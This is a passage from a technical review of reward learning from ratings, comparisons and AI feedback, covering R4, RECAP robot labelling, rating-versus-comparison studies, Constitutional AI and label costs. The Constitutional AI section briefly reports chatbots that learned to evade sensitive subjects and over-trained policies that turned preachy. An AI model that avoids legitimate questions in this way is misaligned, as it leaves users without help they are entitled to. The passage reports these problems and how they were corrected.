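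Drawing one clip from each class also makes R4 less sensitive to imbalance, since a rare class counts as much as a common one. But if a rater has put only one clip in a class, that clip appears in every draw, so a single mistaken rating can do a lot of damage.

### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues proved that a reward function minimises their loss if and only if it gives every clip in a higher class a higher return than every clip in a lower class. The proof assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function in mind and never puts a clip in the wrong class, that the network can represent that function, and that the soft ranks are close enough to the true ranks.

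The guarantee covers only rated clips, so the reward model can still be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour. It also assumes error-free ratings, which is unrealistic, so Kharyal and colleagues separately analysed ratings that contain mistakes. In that case, the loss fits the average rating each clip would get, and the model orders the clips correctly as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. A consistent bias among raters, such as mistaking fast, wild movement for skill, would still distort the model's ordering.

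In a simulated test on the pole-balancing task, some of the ratings were moved up or down by one class. R4 did about as well with 80% of its ratings altered as the older method did with 10% altered.

### R4 in simulation

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE, SURF and the more recent QPA, which collects feedback on the agent's latest behaviour. A program gave all the feedback. Each score is the average of five runs, and the maximum score is 1,000.

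| Task | R4 | White's method | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 has the highest score on five of the six tasks, but on the four-legged robot it is not clearly better than White's method. The statistics for the other tasks are less convincing than the averages. The paper reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all its rivals on three tasks, but its p-values for the learning curves meet its own strict threshold against every rival only on the humanoid. On the walking task, R4's learning curve is not clearly different from QPA's.

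White's method also did unusually badly here. It scored 77 on the walking task, compared with 606 to 931 for a walker in the experiments by Rose and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. Differences in the amount of feedback and the settings probably explain much of that gap.

All the methods had the same feedback budget, but a comparison of two clips counted as one query, so the comparison methods used twice as many clips. At the speeds in White and colleagues' study, a person would need about 71 minutes to give 1,000 ratings and 115 minutes to make 1,000 comparisons, so the budget allowed the comparison methods more human time. But R4 got more information from each query, because the program began by rating walking clips on a scale with 16 classes, later merged into 10, and never made a mistake. A rating on the 16-class scale can carry up to four bits, while a comparison carries at most one,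 but few people could use 16 classes reliably.

### Eight people choose their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from eight people. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, which this time had to hop forward. Raters could use as many classes as they liked, replay a clip, skip it if they were unsure, or add a lower class if a worse clip turned up. Hopper clips could run to 200 steps, longer than in earlier studies, because 50 steps were too few to judge most of them.

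People ended up with between 4 and 12 classes, a little over six on average, and some put only one clip in a class. People also often gave different ratings to clips that the tasks' own reward functions scored about equally. Some of this was surely inconsistency, but the instructions for Reacher were to prefer slow, controlled movement, so people may have noticed differences that counted for little in the programmed reward.

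The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings from each person for each task. Hopper agents trained with R4 reached an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for agents trained with White's method on the same ratings. For Reacher, where all returns are negative, the averages were −28 and −45. Both differences were statistically clear. R4 did only slightly better when a program supplied the ratings.

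This is better evidence for R4 than the simulations, since real ratings were uneven in all the ways the theory assumes they are not. However, the clips came from an agent that had trained on the programmed reward function. They ranged from immediate falls to competent hopping, which gave people plenty of good behaviour to rate. Someone teaching a task with no reward function would have to start by rating failures.

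Sessions took about an hour, and the average workload score on a standard questionnaire was 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). At most five of the eight participants answered the questionnaire, because the researchers added it after three had finished. Seven of the eight worked in computing. The score suggests that rating is easy, but not that it is easier than comparing, since nobody did any comparisons.

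### Success labels for real robots

Work on real robots has returned to an even simpler scale, on which a whole attempt is either a success or a failure. The robots run vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A VLA first learns by imitating people who steer a robot by remote control. To become faster and more reliable than imitation alone makes it, it needs to practise and get feedback on how the practice went.

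Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A person labels each attempt, and the label determines the reward:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeded
- a large negative number for the last step if it failed

In a successful attempt, the return from any moment onwards is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. A T-shirt attempt can last 200 seconds at 50 commands a second, so one label may cover 10,000 commands. To work out which of them helped, a second network, the value function, learns from all the labelled attempts to predict the return from what the cameras show. The method then calculates the advantage of each action over the next 50 steps:

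advantage = rewards over 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts that a half-folded shirt needs another 4,000 steps. If it predicts 3,900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = +50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and the prediction goes up to 4,300, the advantage is −350.

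RECAP trains the policy to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, rather than to maximise this number directly. It labels each action by adding "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. When the robot is deployed, the input always contains "Advantage: positive". During some attempts, a person takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. RECAP labels all these corrections as positive, on the assumption that the person's actions were good.

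| Task | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | Success above 90%, 50% more items an hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 450, plus 287 with corrections | More than twice as many items an hour |
| Making espresso | 414, plus 429 with corrections | More than twice as many drinks an hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Twice as many boxes an hour |

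In a further experiment, a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot managed this 97% of the time. Changing what people count as success can remove a specific fault, but a two-way label still gives an excellent fold the same rating as one that barely passes.

Labelling probably takes less time than any other part of the work. At ten seconds each, labelling 300 attempts would take 50 minutes, while the attempts themselves could take up to 17 hours of robot time. Before each attempt, somebody also has to put a shirt back in the basket or a flat sheet of cardboard back on the table. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system still depends on people for labels, corrections and resets.

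*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops. Attempts take longer when there are more objects to handle, so the method scales the returns by each task's average length. Without this scaling, a robot would seem to be doing badly just because it had a full shelf to stock.

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, went back to a finer scale. People scored the quality of recorded attempts from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches where the robot made a mistake (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). During training, the scores go into the model's input next to the instruction, rather than becoming rewards, so the model learns what a 2 looks like as well as a 5. When the robot runs, the input specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes. With this method, nobody has to decide how much better a 5 is than a 4, and the model can train on clumsy attempts without copying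 them. But it can only reproduce the kinds of behaviour in its data, whereas an agent that maximises a learned reward can search for something better than any clip people have rated.

One label for a whole attempt is still coarse, because an attempt may include a good grasp, a long pause, a fumble and a clever recovery. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that training on the whole attempt teaches the robot to fumble, while discarding it wastes the recovery. In their system, two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among them, resetting scenes and calling for help, and the other takes over by remote control when a robot gets stuck. That leaves nobody to review the recordings, so a model splits them into useful and useless pieces. With the same amount of human correction, adding the useful pieces to the training data made the gains in working speed 1.2 to 3.4 times as large.

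## 2014 to 2026: does a rating or a comparison make better use of a rater's time?

White and colleagues' participants rated robot clips faster than they compared them, while Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because people seemed to make them more consistently. Both could be right, but neither speed nor accuracy is enough to decide which method makes better use of a rater's time, because quick judgements may often be wrong and accurate ones may leave out something the learner needs.

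### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

A comparison inferred from the ratings of two clips may be wrong more often than one a person makes directly. This is the flaw in the simple argument for ratings, which is that two ratings seem to provide a comparison plus additional information.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, 2014) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks, paid them 20 cents each, and randomly assigned them either to score items one at a time or to pick the higher of two. They then converted the scores into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error. The figures here come from the paper's revised version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

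| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
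| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no right answer, so for those the table gives how often workers disagreed with each other.

Comparing led to fewer errors on six of the seven tasks, though some of the gaps are small. The revision also weakened the case for comparing, because it lowered the error for scoring distances from the 46% reported in 2014 to 20%. The times are harder to interpret because they cover a whole task. If workers saw the ten photographs as five pairs, they made only five comparisons in the time shown. Each comparison then took about 6 seconds, while each guess at an age took 7. Workers who scored items also had to give an exact number, which probably takes longer than choosing between bad, neutral and good.

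Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting the scores. Comparisons also cancel out a rater's harshness and shifting standards, two problems that Ziegler and colleagues had with scores from 1 to 10.

### How much noise is too much

A comparison yields only one bit and a score can yield several, so comparisons can have a lower error rate and still provide less information. To weigh these effects, Shah and colleagues used a simple model in which a score is the item's true quality plus a random error with variance s². In a comparison, the rater perceives the difference in quality between two items plus a random error with variance c², and picks the one that seems better.

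Suppose a project spreads n judgements evenly over d items. Each item gets n/d scores, so the average squared error in its estimated quality is

error from scores = s² × d / n

For comparisons it is

error from comparisons = b × c² × d / n

where b allows for how little a single comparison reveals. Comparisons are therefore better when b × c² is less than s². The number of items and the number of judgements cancel out, so a project that doubles its budget has no reason to switch.

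The theory barely constrains b. Under the limits that Shah and colleagues proved in 2014, b could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 80, even in the case where the limits are closest together. Comparisons are certain to be better only if the variance of the scores is more than 80 times as large, so the formula can't settle the question for most real projects.

Their practical advice, which is more useful, is to collect a few scores and a few comparisons on items whose true values are known, and measure the noise in each. They tried this on three of the tasks, combining the answers of five workers at a time. For distances between cities, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two error rates were close, the results were nearly equal (0.358 and 0.350). Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

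### Raters who distort the scale

Random errors average out over many ratings, but a bias does not. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, studied raters whose average ratings put the choices in the right order but misstate how far apart they are. A contextual bandit is a simplified reinforcement learning problem in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward.

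In Ji and colleagues' main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action with true reward r gets an average rating of r². Actions worth 0.8 and 0.9 get 0.64 and 0.81, a gap of 0.17. Actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 get 0.01 and 0.04, a gap of 0.03. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never raises it, so the example fits a harsh rater who barely distinguishes between bad actions better than it fits the rater they describe, who has strong opinions and marks bad things down and good things up.

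The order is still correct, so enough ratings will reveal the best action, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose the average ratings are accurate to within 0.01. An action worth 0.1 has an average rating of 0.01, so the agent can't reliably tell it from a worthless one. To detect an action worth 0.01, whose average rating is 0.0001, the averages must be 100 times as accurate, which takes 10,000 times as many ratings.

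Ji and colleagues proved that, with n ratings, the reward the agent misses shrinks only as n^(−1/4) in the worst case, so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. If people's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with undistorted rewards, the missed reward shrinks as n^(−1/2) with n comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

They also constructed a problem in which a standard, deliberately cautious algorithm never gets close to the best policy, however many ratings it has. Most of the bad actions have at most one rating, and a single unusually high rating makes one of them look best. Collecting more ratings doesn't help because the number of actions in this problem grows as the square of the number of ratings, but few real projects would have that property.

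Both results assume that ratings are biased and comparisons are not. When Ji and colleagues gave comparisons the same distortion, the advantage disappeared. For a choice between two actions, they proved that

ratings needed / comparisons needed < σ² / 4

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the ratings. If ratings are typically off by half the length of the scale, σ² is 0.25 and the agent needs less than a sixteenth as many ratings as comparisons.

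That figure favours ratings too much. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a person only a 73% chance of preferring a perfect action to a worthless one. Few people would choose the worthless action 27% of the time, so the formula greatly overstates the noise in real comparisons of very different actions.

Ji and colleagues reason that people's comparisons probably contain less bias than their ratings, because comparisons have worked so well in practice. This is plausible, and the Mechanical Turk results support it, but the success of systems such as InstructGPT is weak evidence for it because nobody trained a matching system on ratings.

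### What comparisons leave out

The best argument for ratings is that they can show how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that even an unlimited number of error-free comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't always identify the best model.

Their proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for the safe dose of a medicine and the other for a birthday poem. Model A gives the better dose and model B writes the better poem. A hospital and a greeting-card company each have to choose one of these models, and value the improvements differently:

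| | Value of A's better dose | Value of B's better poem | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 1 | A, by 9 |
| Greeting-card company | 1 | 3 | B, by 2 |

Raters at the hospital and the card company both prefer A's response about the medicine and B's poem. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that learns only from comparisons must pick the same model for both. That model will be wrong for the card company if it is A and for the hospital if it is B.

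Training may not be able to produce a model with both A's dose and B's poem, because it often improves some responses at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended up higher than at the start.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each response, so it measures how much people agree, not how much the difference matters. A preference shared by 99% of people gets a larger difference in reward than one shared by 60%. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs therefore get a large difference in reward, even though dangerous advice is a much more serious fault than a spelling mistake.

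An ordinary rating scale only partly solves this. A rater might give the wrong dose a 1 and the right one a 5, then give a clumsy poem a 2 and a good one a 5. The ratings differ by 4 points for the dose and 3 for the poem, though the hospital cares ten times as much about the dose. Whitfill and Slocum reject such scales because a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1 in any definite sense.

### Putting a price on a preference

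They asked raters for an amount of money instead: the most they would be happy to pay to get the better response rather than the worse one. The reward model then learns to match these amounts by minimising

loss = (r₁ − r₂ − w)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards of the better and worse responses and w is the amount. If the rater would pay $5 and the predicted rewards differ by 3, the loss is 4. There is also a version that trains the language model directly, as DPO does.

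Five undergraduates and freelancers, paid about $15 an hour, judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses, naming an amount for how much better one response was than the other. The amounts were hypothetical, and some raters used a reference improvement as their unit instead of dollars. The raters reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing, so the time for 1,000 plain comparisons is enough for 909 to 943 comparisons with amounts. Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation so that raters who named large sums didn't dominate.

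In a small test, raters chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. An algorithm that used the size of each preference favoured the model the rater preferred in 90% of 401 trials, compared with 83% for DPO, which used only the direction.

The results from training a real chatbot are less convincing. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time and the DPO model 51.1%, both barely better than chance. When larger amounts counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of the time and the DPO model 3.8%.

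Changing only the strength of the drift penalty moved the first pair of figures to 65% and 50% in one case, and to 34% for both in another. The proof that plain comparisons omit something is sound, but these experiments don't establish how much adding it improves a chatbot.

### Both kinds of judgement on the same responses

Ratings and comparisons of the same responses often disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate single responses from 1 to 7 and separately compare pairs of them, with ties allowed. For 500 pairs, they checked whether people preferred the higher-rated response.

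| | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same response ahead both ways | 27.3% |
| Tied both ways | 13.3% |
| Tied one way but not the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite responses ahead | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. Chance would give about 33%, given how often each method produced each result. But most of the conflicts involved a tie, and when both methods gave a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

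Some of this is just raters disagreeing. One person's rating differed by about one point from the average of three others, enough to turn a tie into a win. But the method also changed what people paid attention to. In one case, people who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the denser one down heavily for being dense and for not following the instructions.

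Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. When people compared the chosen responses with another model's, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. This isn't a fair test of the two kinds of training data, because an AI model supplied the judgements and gave nearly twice as many comparisons as ratings. But it shows that the evaluation method can affect which kind looks better, and most evaluations of chatbots use comparisons.

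In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a better-matched experiment at Nvidia. For each prompt, three to five people rated two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. The same people then chose the better response and marked it from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. The comparisons were more sensitive than the ratings. People consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

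These comparisons agreed with the ratings far more closely than those collected by Bansal and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness. This is partly because people made each comparison just after writing down their own ratings.

The comparisons were noisy at first, with an agreement score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still differed widely, and dropped another 22% with no clear winner. Agreement rose to 0.88, but the project had also paid for the discarded answers.

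They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Human judgements used | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

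The margin works as it did for Llama 2, by requiring a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. The weight m multiplies the whole loss instead:

loss = −m × ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

The loss is multiplied by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the preferred option scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 for "slightly better" and 0.94 for "much better". The stronger preference therefore has three times the effect on the model, without requiring the scores to differ by any particular amount.

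Ratings scored 93.0 and weighted comparisons 92.7, which is not a meaningful difference. Ignoring the strength of preferences lowered the score by more than that 0.3-point gap. Using both ratings and comparisons gave the best result, and a further adjustment to that model raised its score to 94.1. Raters had also written reasons for their preferences, but models that learned to write such reasons before choosing scored at most 88.1, below the 90.0 of a similar model that learned only to name the better response.

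A reward model trained on ratings gives scores between about 0 and 4 that mean the same thing across prompts, so a developer can discard every response below 3. The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which only make sense relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Simulated raters and equal noise

In 2025, Metz and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons on ten simulated tasks. With error-free feedback, comparisons had no general advantage. When the researchers added errors, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while those trained on descriptions lost less accuracy.

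However, they deliberately gave every kind of feedback a comparable amount of noise. Shah and colleagues had found that people's comparisons usually contain less error than their scores, so equal noise may put comparisons at a disadvantage. The program also left out pairs of clips with nearly equal rewards, which spared the simulated raters the hardest comparisons. It is unclear which choice mattered more.

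Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of reward models trained on all six kinds of feedback. On Cheetah this matched the best single kind, but on the walker it did no better than the average single kind. Wang and colleagues' success with two kinds of judgement therefore doesn't mean that adding more kinds always helps.

### A thumbs-up on its own

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a 2024 method that Whitfill and Slocum class as learning from binary ratings, requires less from raters than a five-point scale or a comparison, because they only give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response. Like DPO, it trains the language model directly, making approved responses more likely than they were under the starting model and rejected ones less likely.

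The main advantage of rating a single response is that nobody has to produce or read a second one. A user who clicks a thumbs-up during an ordinary conversation has already read the answer, so the label takes almost no extra time. But a lenient user and a strict one may give opposite labels to the same mediocre response, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a response was adequate or excellent.

It doesn't solve the two-prompt problem either. Raters at the hospital would probably reject the wrong dose and approve both poems, which correctly favours model A. Raters at the card company would probably do the same, even though the company needs model B.

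### Choosing by the price of a judgement

The formula from Shah and colleagues becomes more practical with prices in it. A fixed budget buys fewer judgements if each one costs more, so the thing to keep low is

noise variance × price per judgement

with the comparison's variance multiplied by b. In White and colleagues' study, a comparison took 1.6 times as long as a rating. To be worth the extra time, comparisons would need an adjusted variance below about 62% of that of ratings. For some robot clips they may well achieve that, but nobody measured it.

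With text, the time needed depends on whether the rater sees the responses together or separately. Suppose a rater takes 60 seconds to read a long prompt, 30 to read each response and 5 to make each judgement. Rating two responses on separate occasions takes 190 seconds because the rater has to read the prompt twice. Comparing them takes 125 seconds. Rating both and then comparing them in one sitting takes 135, only 10 seconds more than the comparison alone. Robot clips have no prompt to read, and a second clip doubles the viewing time.

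Ratings from one careful person with written standards are more comparable than ratings from a changing group of people, whose different habits would cancel out in a comparison. When most behaviour is still terrible, as it is early in a robot's training, raters can record that with ratings, whereas comparisons make them pick meaningless winners. Once most responses are good, the ratings bunch together at the top and comparisons become more informative. If the policy has to give up quality on some prompts to gain it on others, raters need to report how strong their preferences are.

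A project can test most of this by timing its own raters as they judge a few dozen items both by rating and by comparison. If there are no right answers to check against, the same raters can judge the items again a week later. This would measure how consistent they are, but it wouldn't detect a bias that stays the same both times.

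## 2022 to 2026: models take over much of the rating

A language model that can follow a rater's instructions can do much of a rater's job. It can compare two summaries in seconds for a few cents or less, and redo a whole batch overnight if the instructions turn out to be wrong. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model makes the comparisons and the rest of the training pipeline stays the same.

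### From a prompt to a training label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical method, in which a general-purpose language model judges which of two summaries of a text is better. The prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text, both summaries, and an unfinished last line, "Preferred Summary=". A program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, become a label of 0.75 for the first summary and 0.25 for the second.

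Model judges tend to favour a response because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries, their largest judge picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so for 56%. They therefore had the judge rate each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a summary gets 0.75 in the first order and 0.55 in the second, its final label is 0.65.

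The reward model learns from this "soft" label with the usual cross-entropy loss, using 0.65 and 0.35 where a person's plain choice would give 1 and 0. The loss is then lowest when the first summary's predicted score is ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 higher than the second's. With a plain choice, the loss keeps falling as the chosen summary's score rises further above the other's, however close the decision was. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from labels rounded to 0 or 1.

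Model judges usually agree with people more often if they explain their reasoning before answering. But they tend to pick a winner in the explanation, so the probabilities they then give are nearly always close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these raw probabilities gave more extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41. Worked examples often didn't improve agreement. Adding eight of them to Lee and colleagues' detailed instructions for judging summaries lowered the judge's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%.

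### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless chatbot without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model trained to be helpful responded to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then criticised and rewrote its responses according to principles chosen at random. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewrites.

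In the second stage, that model writes two responses to each prompt, and a judge compares them using one of the principles. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Bai and colleagues combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a single reward model. At Lee and colleagues' later estimate of 67 cents per human comparison, having people make the 182,831 comparisons would have cost about $122,000.

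The time saved may matter more than the money. Crowd workers on an earlier Anthropic project had rewarded evasive responses, and the chatbot had learned to avoid sensitive subjects. Correcting that with human raters means writing new guidelines and collecting the labels again, while with a model judge developers can edit a sentence and rerun the program. When over-trained policies became preachy and started telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the judge's principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve.

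Crowd workers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The test favoured the new chatbot, though, because these workers were told to prefer a response that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The human labels came from the earlier project, which had no such instruction. The experiment shows that written principles can replace tens of thousands of labels, but it is weaker evidence that they work better.

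### The same pairs, labelled twice

Lee and colleagues at Google ran a better-controlled comparison of human and model labels. They took existing datasets of human comparisons, including the one Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and had the PaLM 2 language model relabel the same pairs. They then trained one policy on each set of labels and asked people to evaluate the policies' outputs.

| What human evaluators reported | AI labels | Human labels |
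|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful response better than the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Response harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and adjusting for length lowers the figures in the first row to 59% and 61%.

PaLM 2 picked the same summary as the human rater for 78% of pairs. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% agreement among people that Stiennon and colleagues had reported, but the two figures cover different pairs. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident. On the easiest pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' study, raters agreed with researchers about 85% of the time, so PaLM 2 was probably somewhat worse than a person at judging summaries. The reward model trained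 on PaLM 2's labels also predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels, at 74.2% against 79.3%. The two policies still performed about equally well, which suggests that a reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how good the policy will be.

Lee and colleagues also tried doing without the reward model. The judge rated every response from 1 to 10 as the policy trained, and the reward was the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities:

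score = Σ i × P(i)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the weighted average is 7.1, which becomes about 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ziegler and colleagues had abandoned this scale because people used it inconsistently, but an unchanging judge marks every response by the same standard. Its labels also can't go out of date, because it rates what the policy is writing now. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on these scores 60% of the time to those from a policy trained on comparisons by a judge of the same size, or 56% after adjusting for length. However, the judge has to run on every response during training, instead of once on a fixed set of pairs.

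### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues' judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61 for each comparison, twice. At GPT-4's prices in September 2023, that comes to

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The estimate for human raters used Google Cloud's list price for labelling, about 11 cents per 50 words. A post with two summaries averaged 304 words, so labelling one would cost about $0.67. This excludes the cost of training the raters and checking their work.

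Two studies from 2026 give newer figures. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues priced complete training examples. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid for people and models to label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants.

| Source | What one label covers | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Two summaries compared | $0.67 | $0.06 |
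| Banerjee and colleagues | Two chatbot responses compared | $1.30 | $0.010 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Two summaries compared | $1.30 | $0.019 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Two yes-or-no questions about a comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |

The human prices differ by a factor of more than 15, mostly because the tasks differ. A typical TikTok comment, for example, has only 14 words. The model prices in the second and third rows include writing the text and judging each pair 32 times, so a single judgement cost much less than the price shown. One judgement of a pair of summaries cost about 0.06 cents, roughly a fiftieth of what Lee and colleagues had estimated three years earlier.

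In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported that computing cost about as much as their raters. For language models, human labels now cost far more than training. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), Wang, Verma and colleagues measured training costs of at most 0.03 cents per example for models of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 50 cents to a dollar for a human label. Synthetic labels also cost more than the training, at about a tenth of a cent each.

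### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost instead of equal numbers of examples, because cheap labels are a good deal only if they train a good model. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on helpful conversation and on summarizing Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO.

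For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model played an invented person, wrote a conversation or a post, and produced two responses. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the responses 32 times in random order, and the majority result determined which was preferred. The human data came from existing datasets, three for helpfulness and the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues for summarization. The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, plus $13,000 for human data only. A hundred dollars bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic conversations.

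A third model, gpt-oss-20b, scored the results by comparing each trained model's response with the one people had preferred in the original dataset, on 2,048 test prompts per task.

Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data did at least as well as every human source at every budget where they trained on both. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which models stopped improving and some got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the synthetic text came from one small model and all the labels from one judge, so later examples probably added little.

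Human data improved slowly and kept improving. With $13,000 of it, Llama and Qwen overtook their best synthetic results on helpfulness, but Olmo did not. On summarization no model caught up. Qwen could already summarize a little before any training, and human data at first made it worse:

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
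| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic. On summarization, Llama's win rate with these mixtures was 52–56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining AI and human labels. Neither team tried giving each source a separate role, such as starting with synthetic data and then paying people to compare the improved model's responses.

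### Doubts about the comparison

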